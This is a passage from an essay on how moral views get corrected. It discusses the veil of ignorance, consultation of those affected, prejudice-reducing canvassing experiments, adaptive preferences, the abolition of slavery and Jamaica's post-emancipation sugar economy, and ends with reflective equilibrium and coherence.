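A participant's expected benefit is the total benefit divided by *n*, so the option with the largest total always gives her the highest expected benefit. A selfish participant who calculates correctly will therefore choose the greater good whether or not it is right. Rawls did not let his parties assume any odds, and he thought they would guard against ending up in the worst position. Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, also criticize the exercise for its known odds and its appeal to self-interest.

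In a different set-up, people behind the veil of ignorance favoured a different principle. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, participants chose a rule for how an AI assistant would help a group whose members had unequal advantages. Those who did not know their own position tended to choose helping the worst off over maximising the group's total. In three of the experiments, they were also more likely than those who knew their position to keep their principle when a change of position gave them a selfish reason to drop it.

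The exercise seems to reduce self-serving bias. During the pandemic, members of Huang's team asked Americans whether a hospital could give its last ventilator to a 25-year-old when a 65-year-old had arrived moments earlier. Among participants aged 60 or over, 62% of those who had first imagined an even chance of being either patient thought it acceptable, compared with 33% of those who had not. The sample included only 110 people of that age, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

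But selfishness is only part of the councillors' problem. In these experiments, the researchers listed everyone involved and what would happen to each of them. The councillors would have to write that list themselves, and they would describe the pedestrian's winter as drivers imagine it. A committee at Cornell in 1970 could have been perfectly fair behind the veil and still never have thought to include Wood's situation.

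### Consulting outsiders and those affected

Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, argued that Rawls's procedure also leaves out foreigners. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he calls the procedure closed impartiality because only members of the society choose its principles, and they may all share the same prejudice. He prefers open impartiality, which takes account of views from elsewhere and which he finds in Smith's work. One of Smith's examples was the killing of unwanted newborns in ancient Greece, which both Plato and Aristotle accepted. An Athenian who listened fairly to every other citizen might have heard no objection to it.

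Sen wants outsiders to contribute reasons for insiders to examine, but he does not give outsiders a vote. This is sensible because outsiders make mistakes too, as colonial officials often did about the people they ruled. But it lets the Athenian dismiss a foreigner's horror as ignorance of Greek ways. He would find that harder if visitors from several unconnected places gave him the same reason, just as agreement between thermometers is better evidence when their makers did not copy one another. Outsiders may still lack the relevant experience. A councillor visiting from Spain could ask why the pavements are cleared last, but she could not describe a fall on the ice from experience.

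The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives the people affected a stronger role. In his view, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept the foreseeable consequences of everyone following it. They must be able to accept them in a discussion that excludes nobody and is decided only by the better argument. He objected that behind Rawls's veil, each person can reason alone. In a real discussion, the councillors would have to answer the woman with the pram, and she could reject their answer.

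If Habermas's requirement meant actual agreement, a single slaveholder could veto abolition. Habermas can reply that the slaveholder would have no argument the slaves could accept. But somebody then has to judge which refusals are reasonable, and people who disagree about the norm will probably disagree about that too. His requirement works better as a check on the discussion than as a way of deciding which norm is right. For example, people who cannot agree on a fair order for clearing snow may still agree that no pedestrian has been heard.

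The councillors could use all three methods. Reasoning behind the veil of ignorance may make them less selfish, and visitors may question what the whole town takes for granted. But to learn about the walk to the clinic, they have to ask the people who make it.

### Conversations that reduce prejudice

Hearing from people is useful only if it sometimes changes minds. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested whether it can in a field experiment in South Florida, sending 56 canvassers to voters' doors to talk about transgender people. The canvassers asked each voter to recall being judged negatively for being different, and encouraged them to see how this resembled what transgender people go through. The conversations lasted about ten minutes. A comparison group talked about recycling instead.

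Before this, 1,825 voters had filled in what looked like an unrelated survey, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of the conversations. They followed up with the 501 people across both groups who came to the door. Those who had talked about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them on a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer", and were still more accepting three months later. Whether the canvasser was transgender made no clear difference.

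The researchers also asked about a local law that protected transgender people from discrimination. In the first two follow-up surveys, the two groups supported it equally. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", so they defined it from the third survey on. The people who had discussed the subject then supported the law more than the recycling group did, by 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to 3. People may fail to apply a moral attitude they hold to a law because they do not know whom the law is about.

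*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three later experiments with 6,869 voters that tested which part of the conversation mattered. In the first, canvassers talked with voters about unauthorized immigrants. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. When canvassers also listened without judging and exchanged stories with the voter, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. This effect is small, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd if attitudes follow a bell curve. The other two experiments, on prejudice against transgender people, found effects of 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations.

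Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, tested recalling one's own experience of being judged separately from other uses of stories, and found that it wasn't necessary to reduce prejudice. Their results supported what they call perspective-getting, in which the voter hears about someone else's experience. This fits the experiment with couples, although that experiment measured accuracy rather than attitudes.

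None of these experiments shows that the new attitudes are better. To explain the effect, Kalla and Broockman suggest that people absorbed in a story are less critical and argue back less, which gives some cause for concern. A canvasser with a frightening story about immigrants might use the same method to move voters the other way, and an invented story might work as well as a true one. The Florida voters' support for the law survived an advertisement attacking it, but that doesn't settle whether their new attitudes were better, because people can also hold on to a dogma when it is attacked.

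Some of these voters may still have corrected a mistake. If a man opposed the law because he believed that transgender people were dangerous, hearing how one of them lives gave him information relevant to that belief. One story cannot refute a claim about a whole group, but it can give him reason to look for better evidence. His change of mind would be easier to trust if he could say what he had learned and it turned out to be true. We cannot tell from a ten-point rise on a scale which voters could do this.

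### Who counts as affected

Anyone who wants to hear from everyone a decision affects must first work out who those people are. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, which depends on who takes part. Deciding which effects count also requires moral judgment. A law that allows two women to marry affects a man who cannot bear the thought of it, at least in the sense that it upsets him, but most supporters of the law would deny that his distress counts in the way the couple's interests do.

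A group can hear anyone who says that a decision affects him and decide afterwards how much the effect matters, because listening to a claim does not mean granting it. If the list of people to consult is provisional, people left off it can challenge it. Drawing up the list requires some moral view, at least that what happens to these people might matter, but that view can be corrected, so it is not a fixed standard.

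This reply works only among people who are willing to listen. A slaveholder who thinks that slaves have no claims will see no point in asking them, and Elizabeth Anderson argues that power over others makes people more likely to overlook such claims. The procedure cannot make him start asking, so he would need another reason to suspect an error, such as an inconsistency that someone he respects points out.

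### When testimony conflicts

People left out of a discussion do not all agree with one another. In 1911, for example, American women founded a national association to oppose votes for women. A legislator who set out to listen to women would have heard from opponents of women's suffrage as well as supporters.

A legislator considering women's suffrage could begin by separating what each woman reported about her own life from what she claimed about other women. If one woman did not want to vote and another did, both could be telling the truth, and the first woman's contentment was no reason to refuse the second. Some opponents also claimed that the vote would burden women or damage families. Women had no special authority on these predictions, but legislators could compare them with what happened in states where women already voted.

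The same distinction helps with the headmaster's former pupils. One remembers being afraid, while another insists that the cane made a man of him. Eyal and colleagues note that people report their conscious attitudes fairly well but can be inaccurate when they explain their own mental processes. The first pupil is describing a feeling, whereas the second is explaining what formed his character, and he cannot know how he would have turned out without the cane. Still, the second pupil may be right and the first may be exaggerating, so the headmaster would do well to find out whether boys who never met one another remember the same thing.

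### Wishes that have adapted to circumstances

The people who suffer most may report that all is well. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster gave the best-known account of this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People can likewise stop wanting what they cannot have, without noticing why. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less.

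Sen often cited a health survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Hardly any of the widows did, although they were among the most deprived people in Bengal. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum met a woman in southern India who had carried bricks for most of her life. Men at the kiln earned more and could be promoted, and she had long accepted this as the way things were.

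If the contentment of people who have lost hope counts as evidence that their society treats them well, then a society will look better the more thoroughly it crushes people's hopes. But discounting contentment can also lead to mistakes. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and others may dismiss this as mere adaptation because they cannot imagine it. Someone who discounts testimony whenever it surprises her cannot use it to correct her views. Nussbaum uses a list of central human capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's environment, to decide which wishes to question. She expects people to revise the list through discussion, so she does not treat it as a fixed standard. Still, a person whose wishes conflict with the list could fairly ask why it should override them.

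The best answer is to change the conditions and ask again. Elster's fox could find out whether the grapes were sour if someone lowered the branch. Similarly, a woman who says she does not mind earning less can learn what the men earn, talk to other women at the kiln and have a real chance at the better job. If she then wants equal pay, she has corrected her own view without anyone overruling her. If she still does not mind, her testimony deserves more weight than before.

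This test is imperfect, because new opportunities also create new wants. A man who buys a car may soon be unable to imagine life without one, but that doesn't prove he was deceived when he was content to walk. Some people also cannot safely try the alternative. But we can often ask others who have lived both ways, including those who had the better option and gave it up.

### Those who cannot speak

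Habermas's requirement cannot apply directly to babies, animals and future people, because they cannot take part in a discussion or accept or reject a norm. Someone who speaks for them may be mistaken about their interests, and will never hear a complaint from them. The difficulty varies a good deal between these groups.

Adults can report what they went through as children, before they had words for it or before anyone would listen. Bartlett's article responds to work by Arlene Lo, who applies the idea of hermeneutical injustice to child victims of abuse. An abused child may lack a concept that every adult around her has. Adults should therefore ask questions she can answer and pay attention to how she behaves, and should not take her silence to mean that nothing is wrong. Memories of early childhood are unreliable, so later testimony cannot replace asking and observing at the time.

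Animals cannot tell us what their lives are like, but we can learn about their preferences by letting them choose. In 1965 a British government committee recommended against floors of fine hexagonal wire for caged hens because it assumed the wire was uncomfortable. The committee members had sincerely tried to imagine what it was like to be a hen, but when Barry Hughes and Arthur Black let hens choose in 1973, the birds preferred the fine wire to the heavier kind the committee had recommended. The experiment corrects a view about what hens prefer. It does not show that they are content to live in cages, and animals sometimes choose what harms them. It also does not settle whether hens' preferences should count for anything. To decide that, a person may have to compare hens with beings whose preferences she already respects.

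Future people have no behaviour for anyone to observe. How the present generation shapes the world will partly determine which people exist and what they want. Wales has a commissioner to represent future generations, but he can only infer what they need. His inferences are most reliable for interests that almost anybody would have, such as clean water and uncontaminated soil. People alive today were once future people themselves, so they can also say what they wish earlier generations had done about lead pipes or deforestation. Their testimony is good evidence about harms that people have already suffered, but it will not reveal new kinds of harm.

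## The abolition of slavery as a test of the three kinds of feedback

The captives on John Newton's ships could complain to him directly, whereas future people cannot complain to anyone alive today. Newton was an English slave-ship captain who later became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace". According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which summarises a lecture by Elizabeth Anderson, he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the slave trade. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. He left the sea in 1754 and condemned the trade in print in 1788. For more than thirty years he had known what the trade did to people and had professed principles that seem to forbid it.

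Anderson uses the history of abolition to ask what corrects moral views. In lectures and papers from 2014 to 2016, she argues that moral arguments did little to change the minds of slavery's defenders. She gives much more credit to resistance, mass campaigning and the experience of emancipation.

### Arguments that slaveholders could answer

*Moral bias and corrective practices* (Anderson, 2015) examines the American dispute over slavery. Abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would want others to treat them. Slaveholders accepted the rule too, but could reply that if they were slaves they would want a kind master, so the rule required them to be kind. This reply has some force because the rule needs some limit. A judge who would hate to go to prison does not have to release every thief. But slaveholders and abolitionists disagreed about whether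 a master had any more right to his slave's labour than a thief has to stolen goods, and the rule doesn't settle that question.

Role reversal failed for similar reasons. An abolitionist imagined himself in chains with his own abilities and ambitions, while a slaveholder who thought Africans were like children would imagine having a child's needs and conclude that he would be better off with an owner. Both did the exercise correctly, given what they believed about Black people.

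Anderson thinks reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists either. Many white abolitionists shared the slaveholders' belief in Black inferiority, their respect for authority and their reverence for the Bible, which regulates slavery without plainly forbidding it. A slaveholder could reconcile these views with slavery with little difficulty. The simulations of reflective equilibrium also suggest this, since almost any belief can survive if related beliefs support it.

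Some of the shared premises were factual, however. Whether freed people could support themselves, for example, was something that people could find out.

### How power biases moral belief

Even opponents of slavery could underrate its victims' claims. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, a podcast interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson discusses the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet. Condorcet argued that denying women equal rights violated their rights, so the denial should end at once. He thought slavery also violated the rights of slaves, but he proposed to free them so gradually that most of those born in his day would remain slaves for decades. Anderson attributes the difference to bias.

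Condorcet treated the cases differently because he thought that sudden emancipation would ruin the slaveholders and wreck the economy, and he had no such fear about votes for women. But he was assuming that slaves should suffer to protect other people's fortunes. His method did not require him to defend that assumption to the slaves, which he would have found hard to do.

Anderson argues that power distorts moral belief because powerful people can impose rules that suit them on others who have little choice but to comply, and then mistake this compliance for agreement. They can ignore criticism because their lives go on unchanged when they do. They may still be sincere, as many slaveholders apparently were. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were content and better off than Northern workers, whose employers dismissed them when trade was bad.

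Anderson compares this with the wishful thinking of medical researchers, who use blind trials because they can't correct for their hopes just by trying harder to be objective. She thinks moral inquiry needs corrective techniques too. Her main one is contention, by which she means complaints, demands and disruption that make it hard for the powerful to carry on as usual. She claims only that conclusions reached after such correction deserve more confidence, not that they must be true.

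### Resistance and campaigning

Anderson's best example is the evidence against the claim that slaves were content. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south in any numbers to become slaves. This evidence did not depend on anyone's moral principles, and because escape was dangerous, it was hard to dismiss as the opinion of a few malcontents. Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana physician, tried to explain it away in 1851 by claiming that slaves who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania.

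Slaves who stayed on the plantations also resisted. They left without a pass, broke tools, or killed and roasted the master's pigs. Anderson counts each such act as a declaration that the slave did not accept the system. Their refusal matters to her because, as a contractualist, she holds that the principles of right and wrong are those everyone could agree to live by. But a slave who stole a pig may only have been hungry. The escapes are better evidence, because a runaway usually gave up home and family to get away from slavery itself.

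In Britain, opponents of the slave trade founded a national society in 1787. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes large numbers of pamphlets, poems and sermons, petitions from all over the country, and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the campaign for a time. Persistent activists at home and resistance by enslaved people abroad revived it. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

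The British campaign also limits what Anderson can conclude about argument. Its pamphlets and sermons were full of arguments, and most of their audience owned no slaves. Perhaps the Golden Rule could persuade a shopkeeper in Leeds but not a planter, who had much more to lose by applying it. In that case, arguments failed in the American South because of who heard them, and a reformer should take them to people with no stake in the matter.

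### Three experiments with free labour

After abolition, people could learn from experience what free labour was like. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in living, like Owen's factory village. She argues that such experiments are more likely to correct bias when everyone they affect can help design them and interpret the results. Hardly anyone in power planned these experiments to include everyone affected in this way.

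**Haiti.** In 1791, slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began what The New York Review of Books calls the largest and most successful slave revolt in history. French commissioners abolished slavery there in 1793, and France extended abolition to its other colonies in 1794. Sugar production had almost ceased, according to the London Review of Books' *The Common Wind*. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who came to govern the colony, set out to restore production. His biographer Madison Smartt Bell, quoted in Black Agenda Report, writes that Toussaint wanted to prove to Europe "that slavery was not necessary to the success of the plantation economy".

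The freed people did not want to take part in this demonstration. The history textbook *Freedoms Won* explains that liberty for them meant not working on plantations under a system that controlled their lives. Toussaint therefore ordered former plantation labourers back to the estates where they had been slaves, on pain of arrest. He was testing whether plantations could operate without slavery, but the labourers wanted to find out whether they could live without working on them. Haiti became independent in 1804, and in 1826 its president, Jean-Pierre Boyer, tried to tie workers to the estates again with a rural code, but he could not make most of them comply.

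**Jamaica.** According to *A New System of Restraint*, abolitionists, officials and free Jamaicans saw the Haitian Revolution as a bloody catastrophe. They concluded that abolition should be orderly, that freed people should keep growing crops for export, and that a new form of restraint should replace slavery. From 1834, the British government turned slaves into "apprentices". EuropeNow's *Damon’s Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* explains that field workers owed their former owners forty and a half hours of unpaid work a week until 1840. Domestic and skilled workers were to go free in 1838. The apprentices' unpaid work was in effect part of the compensation their owners received for freeing them.

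After protests about the cruelty of this system, everyone became fully free on 1 August 1838. Planters had predicted riots and revenge, but the governor, Sir Lionel Smith, reported that not one drunken person had disturbed the day. The question now was whether free people would work on sugar estates, and on what terms. Abolitionists had promised that wages would get more work out of people than the whip had.

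**The United States.** In November 1861, early in the Civil War, the Union navy captured the Sea Islands of South Carolina. The planters fled, leaving about 10,000 slaves behind. Northern missionaries and businessmen arrived in 1862 to show that free people would grow cotton for wages, a project known as the Port Royal Experiment. Many of the freed people preferred to grow food for themselves, since cotton was the crop their masters had forced on them.

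After the war, freed people asked above all for land. In January 1865, General William Sherman had set aside a strip of the coast for them in plots of up to forty acres, but President Andrew Johnson soon returned most of it to its former owners. That November, Mississippi passed a law requiring Black people to show written proof of employment every January. Freed people across the South refused to keep working in gangs under an overseer. Many became sharecroppers, who farmed a plot as a family and gave the landowner part of the crop. They gained some control over their working day but often fell deep into debt.

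Anderson claims that in all three countries the freed people's participation led to more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have produced alone. Nobody can observe what would have happened without their participation, but apprenticeship gives some idea, since Parliament designed it without consulting the apprentices. She also thinks that the freed people partly corrected racist views of Black people. The argument over Jamaica shows that this correction was incomplete.

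### Why Jamaica's sugar exports fell

By the 1850s, planters and their friends saw Jamaica as proof that emancipation had failed. The Westminster Review's *British Philanthropy and Jamaica Distress*, published in 1853 while America still had slaves, set out to answer them. It compared British sugar imports in the three years up to 1838 with those in the three years up to 1851. The figures are yearly averages in hundredweights, each about 51 kilograms.

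| Source of sugar | 1836–38 | 1849–51 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | 1,003,840 | 612,109 | −39% |
| Other British sugar colonies | 3,019,501 | 3,191,949 | +6% |
| Total | 4,023,341 | 3,804,058 | −5% |

In 1849, the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle blamed the decline on the freed people, depicting them as sitting up to their ears in pumpkins while the sugar rotted. The Westminster Review answered that the planters had driven willing workers away, citing reports from the governor and his magistrates, who had less reason than missionaries to take the workers' side. Planters served notices to quit and demanded heavy rents to force wages down. Some charged each family member separate rent, including children over ten. In 1839, Smith wrote that many magistrates had reported rents higher than wages, so a labourer could work all week and end up owing his employer money.

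The freed people also exposed an inconsistency in the planters' position. During apprenticeship, a worker could buy his freedom early at a price set by three magistrates, two of them local men who were probably planters. By 1836, a thousand apprentices had paid a total of £32,000. These valuations put a day's work at as much as two shillings and sixpence. When the planters had to pay for the work themselves, they called that wage unreasonable, but labourers thought they should be paid what their masters had said their work was worth.

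Many labourers left. The Baptist missionary William Knibb bought estates and divided them into free villages. When planters sold off the mountain land where slaves had grown their own food, hoping to make workers more dependent on wages, the best workers bought it. The price of yams doubled, and growing them became more attractive than cutting cane. One English visitor complained that a Black man should not be allowed to buy land because he "cultivates it very carefully" and gradually hems in the plantations, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that such a man was too idle to work.

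The timing of the decline helps decide between the explanations. Exports fell from more than a million hundredweights in 1838 to 795,000 in 1839 and little more than 500,000 in 1840, then averaged over 600,000 a year for the next twelve years. If freed people had been growing idler as they forgot slavery, exports should have kept falling. Planters had also been in distress before emancipation. In 1792, when they still had slaves and a protected market, Jamaica's assembly reported that creditors had forced the sale of 177 estates in twenty years.

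But the Westminster Review was defending a cause of its own. It presented the rise in exports from the other colonies as a success for freedom, although one of those colonies, Mauritius, had brought in more than 100,000 Indian labourers by 1852. The Review itself reported that planters there held these workers in conditions close to slavery. Its comparison also begins in the years of apprenticeship, so it does not compare freedom with full slavery.

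Historians still disagree about these events. Pieter Emmer, in *The Big Disappointment*, thinks that abolitionists blamed the planters to avoid admitting that their own hopes had been unrealistic. He argues that research since the 1970s has shown that planters were efficient managers who quickly adopted new machinery and crops. After emancipation they raised wages, but this often reduced the supply of labour, because people who needed little cash could earn it in fewer days. Planters did evict people in Jamaica, but Emmer considers the freed people's own decisions more important. On some small, crowded islands with no spare land, plantations prospered without new workers. His explanation fits the timing as well as the Westminster Review's does, since people who wanted land would leave soon after they were free to go.

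| Who judged | What they wanted from emancipation | How they explained the fall in exports |
|---|---|---|
| Planters and Carlyle | a steady supply of cheap labour | Freed people were idle |
| Westminster Review | proof that free labour pays | Planters cheated workers who were willing |
| Emmer | higher incomes for freed people | Freed people chose independence and became poorer |
| Freed people who left | land and control of their own time | They had better things to do than cut cane |

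The last row is an inference from what people did, because most of their surviving complaints come from officials who wrote them down.

Further research could settle some of this disagreement. Emmer says that freed people's living standards and life expectancy fell, but he admits that there are no records of incomes or death rates for those who left the plantations. Better records could show how much poorer they became, if they did, but not whether the change was a failure. If a woman knows that the estate pays more and still prefers her own field, her choice is evidence that she values something else more than the higher wage. Emmer concludes that slavery had failed to educate people for a market economy, but a person who works less once he has enough money may understand the market well.

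Sugar exports were therefore a poor measure of whether emancipation had succeeded. They reflected its effects on planters and merchants. The people emancipation was supposed to benefit had never agreed to be judged by how much sugar they grew, and even their defenders at the Westminster Review seldom questioned the measure.

### Why the British campaign began when it did

Slaves had always resisted slavery, so resistance cannot explain why a mass movement against it arose in Britain in the late 1780s. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book on the subject, the historian Christopher Brown points to the American Revolution. During the conflict, American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters for slavery. Almost everyone in the empire except the slaves had gained from keeping quiet about slavery, but now each side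 could use it against the other. Brown thinks the Revolution created the conditions for a movement but did not cause it.

Brown also doubts that people first had to discover that slavery was wrong. Many Britons read about the slave trade with horror but did nothing. He thinks this gap between holding a value and acting on it is normal. The Quakers led the way, but at first they were mainly concerned with what it meant to be a good Quaker. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson was in his early twenties and hoped to make his name. Brown considers such motives ordinary and compatible with sincerity.

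If he is right, abolition was partly a change in conduct by people whose moral views were already sound. They needed to find the contradiction harder to live with more than they needed to notice it. Campaigners helped by making the trade visible. They circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold, and Josiah Wedgwood's pottery made medallions of a kneeling slave asking, "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" This explanation does not fit the many planters who apparently believed what they wrote in defence of slavery.

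Brown agrees with Anderson that hardly any of the abolitionists asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves, and that nearly all expected them to go on working much as before. This helps explain why so many abolitionists were disappointed when freed Jamaicans bought land.

Economic explanations hold that the Industrial Revolution gave money and organisation to new social groups who had little invested in slavery and whose values differed from those of the old elite. Once these groups began to campaign, less powerful people who shared their values could join in. By the 1830s, about a fifth of Britons over fifteen had signed a petition against slavery. This account fits Anderson's view of power only loosely. People who gained little from slavery had less reason to excuse it, but more than 10,000 people in Manchester signed a petition against the slave trade in 1787, when the town's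 mills were spinning cotton that slaves had grown.

These explanations can all be true. Industry may explain who was able to campaign, the Revolution why they took up this issue, and resistance why the issue did not go away. But Brown's account makes the result look much less secure. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and that other countries abolished it largely because of Britain's example or its navy. A country that gives up slavery because a foreign navy forces it to has not corrected a moral view, though its people may do so later.

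### Whether moral reasoning caused the change

Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell give moral reasoning a much larger role than Anderson does. In their 2022 book *A Better Ape*, they argue that consistency reasoning, the comparison of similar cases, has helped bring about moral progress. When people are better informed about others and can reason together, they tend to extend moral concern to more people and treat them more equally. Someone who learns what slaves suffer, and that they are as capable as anyone else, no longer has a reason to treat them differently. Kumar and Campbell apply this theory to the abolition of slavery and to changing attitudes towards women and gay people.

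Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, conclude that nobody knows whether moral reasoning directly causes moral progress, meaning that a whole society changes because enough people reason their way to better beliefs. They find the evidence from both psychological experiments and historical cases inadequate.

Kumar and Campbell's main experimental evidence comes from order effects in the trolley cases. As Rehren and Blunden point out, these experiments did not measure consistency reasoning, and psychologists have other explanations for the results. The effects are also small. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment, reading the footbridge case first moved the average verdict on the switch case by half a point on a seven-point scale, a much smaller change than giving up the belief that slavery is just. Small changes might add up, but only if people often reason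 about moral questions and the changes last. Rehren and Blunden know of no studies that establish either condition.

The historical argument has to show first that better factual beliefs led to better moral ones. Rehren and Blunden raise several difficulties:

- **Access is not belief.** The internet has given people far more scientific information, but average scientific knowledge has hardly changed.
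- **The same individuals must change.** Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 30 learn about conditions on slave ships and 30 turn against the trade. These could be the same 30 people or two entirely separate groups, and the totals for the town would be the same.
- **The order may be the reverse.** People may first turn against the trade and then read about it.
- **Something else may cause both.** A religious revival, for example, could lead people to read pamphlets and also to condemn slavery.

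Even if better information changed moral beliefs, it might have done so through sympathy, shame or the wish to fit in. Research suggests that contact between social groups reduces prejudice mainly by changing how people feel, and less through what they learn.

Kumar and Campbell could reply that they never offered a complete explanation, and they do say that cultural, political and legal forces also mattered. But then they need to say how much reasoning contributed, and no one can measure that for the 1780s. They could also argue that reasoning worked indirectly, because a few people reasoned their way to abolition and others followed out of admiration or because of law or social pressure. Rehren and Blunden leave this possibility open, but Kumar and Campbell's theory excludes the influence of prestigious people, and they think progress lasts longer when it rests on an appreciation of reasons.

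Their best reply is probably that feeling and reasoning are hard to separate, because emotional reactions supply the judgments that people compare. Wedgwood's medallion appealed to people's sympathy, but its question was also a challenge to find a difference between the kneeling man and themselves. This reply makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because almost any change of heart could then count as reasoning.

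Rehren and Blunden's standards are strict, but they are fair to apply to anyone who advises activists on how to bring about progress, as Kumar and Campbell do. The same standards also count against Anderson. Two earlier events could both have contributed to Parliament's abolition of slavery in 1833. Jamaican slaves rebelled in the winter of 1831–32, and in 1832 Parliament reformed its own elections, and slaveholders' allies lost many of their seats. Historians can use letters, speeches and votes to judge how much each event mattered, but they cannot observe what Parliament would have done without the rebellion.

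The evidence does support some narrower conclusions. Arguments alone were not enough to make most slaveholders give up their slaves. Freed people got more control over their work than the planners of emancipation had intended, largely by refusing the terms on offer. It is much less certain whether these events changed many people's moral beliefs or only what they could get away with.

### Knowing the answer beforehand

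Philosophers choose abolition as an example because everyone now agrees that it was an improvement. Someone deciding in 1790 could not use that agreement, and mass campaigning would not have shown her which side was right. In 1780, tens of thousands of people had signed a petition against a law that eased restrictions on Catholics, and the petition's supporters then rioted in London for days. In 1846, Jamaica's assembly told the Queen that Britain's oppression of slaveholders, by freeing their slaves, was unparalleled in history.

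Anderson would answer that contention corrects bias when it comes from people with less power. This condition excludes the planters, but it less clearly excludes the rioters, many of whom were poor. It also does not establish whether the demands of people with less power are just.

To learn whether contention generally improves moral views, researchers would also have to examine campaigns that made things worse, because successes alone can't show how often contention helps. They would have to use present moral views to judge which campaigns made things better or worse. This is hardly a worry for slavery, since few convictions are more secure than that it was wrong, but for disputes that are still open, it would mean assuming an answer to the question in dispute.

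Brown compares slavery with eating meat. He thinks most people already know that eating meat is cruel, and that later generations may wonder how anyone could have done it. He may be right, though a person deciding what to eat now can't consult those generations, and the animals can't argue their own case. But she can find out how farmers treat the animals, and ask herself whether she would accept her reasons for eating them as an excuse for something else.

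## Whether coherent moral views are more credible for being coherent

If coherence makes moral views more credible, then it seems to make a coherent defense of slavery more credible too. Someone who asks whether her reasons for eating meat would excuse other things may end up with coherent moral views. A slave-owning planter who had an answer to every abolitionist argument may have had coherent views too. Both would have avoided the errors that a contradiction reveals, but they could still disagree about almost everything else.

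One could avoid this conclusion by saying that coherence makes a person's judgments more credible only if they deserved some trust to begin with. Philosophers use the term "initial credibility" for the reason, if any, to trust a judgment before considering how it fits with others.

### A coherent duty to kill at random

Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium relies on the judgments a person is confident of. In 1979, the American philosopher Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given any reason to think such judgments are more credible than others. If they aren't, a person may adjust her judgments until they agree and be left with a consistent fiction. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, quote his later remark that the method seems to be no more than a "re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices".

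R. M. Hare and Peter Singer had already raised doubts about the origins of such judgments in the early 1970s. Hare thought many of them simply reflect a person's upbringing. Singer suggested they may derive from abandoned religions, warped ideas about sex, or customs that once helped a group survive. A conviction with such an origin may still be true. A rule against killing neighbours, for example, could have helped a group survive because it was a good rule. But if a woman knows she would have been just as sure of the opposite had she grown up elsewhere, her confidence is poor evidence that she is right.

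In 2010, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath illustrated the objection with an imagined man whose considered judgments include the belief that there is a moral duty to kill people at random. He is calm, knows the facts and has nothing to gain, so his belief passes Rawls's tests for a considered judgment. He then brings his principles and other judgments into line with it. Kelly and McGrath conclude that reflective equilibrium is not enough to make a belief reasonable. Most people who reach equilibrium hold more reasonable beliefs than he does, and the difference must lie at least partly in the judgments they started with.

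This man's other views are hard to fill in. If he also believes that nobody should cause pointless suffering, that belief counts against the duty to kill, and he will probably find no other belief to support it. Beisbart and Brun point out that the method puts pressure on judgments that lack support as well as on those that contradict others. To keep the duty, he would have to believe that grief does not matter, that nobody has a claim to go on living, and much else that hardly anyone believes. The method therefore still puts pressure on a monstrous conviction when the person's other convictions are mostly ordinary. But the example does show that this pressure comes from those other convictions, so a man who lacks them will not feel it.

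T. M. Scanlon replies that the method justifies beliefs through the process of examining and revising them. Someone who has done this usually has a more credible view than someone who has thought about a few cases and contradicted himself in some of them. That is true of most people, but it does not help with the killer, who has also been through the process. Scanlon also denies that we must accept someone's principles as justified because he searched for equilibrium conscientiously. He says we should find where that person's decisions first differed from ours and ask whose decision was better. This is sensible, but it concedes most of Kelly and McGrath's argument. If a conscientious search can end in an unjustified view, something other than equilibrium has to explain why ours is justified.

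According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Knight compares the killer to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism. The scientist may appear to follow every scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions, but nobody takes this as a reason to give up the procedures. Knight would also allow the belief in a duty to kill as a starting point, for much the same reason that he allows judgments based on factual mistakes. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* likewise argues that people can reach reasonable views without first applying a strong external filter to their judgments.

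Knight is right that a method can be good even though some people get bad results from it. But we can name evidence the creationist is ignoring, such as fossils and the ages of rocks, and he would have to ignore it whatever he believed at the start. Brandt, Hare and Singer were asking whether the killer is ignoring anything comparable.

### Judgments as witnesses

In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the standard account of how coherence can add credibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes his example of several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Although no single witness deserves much trust, their agreement makes the story much more probable, because witnesses who had not spoken to one another would be very unlikely to all invent the same falsehood.

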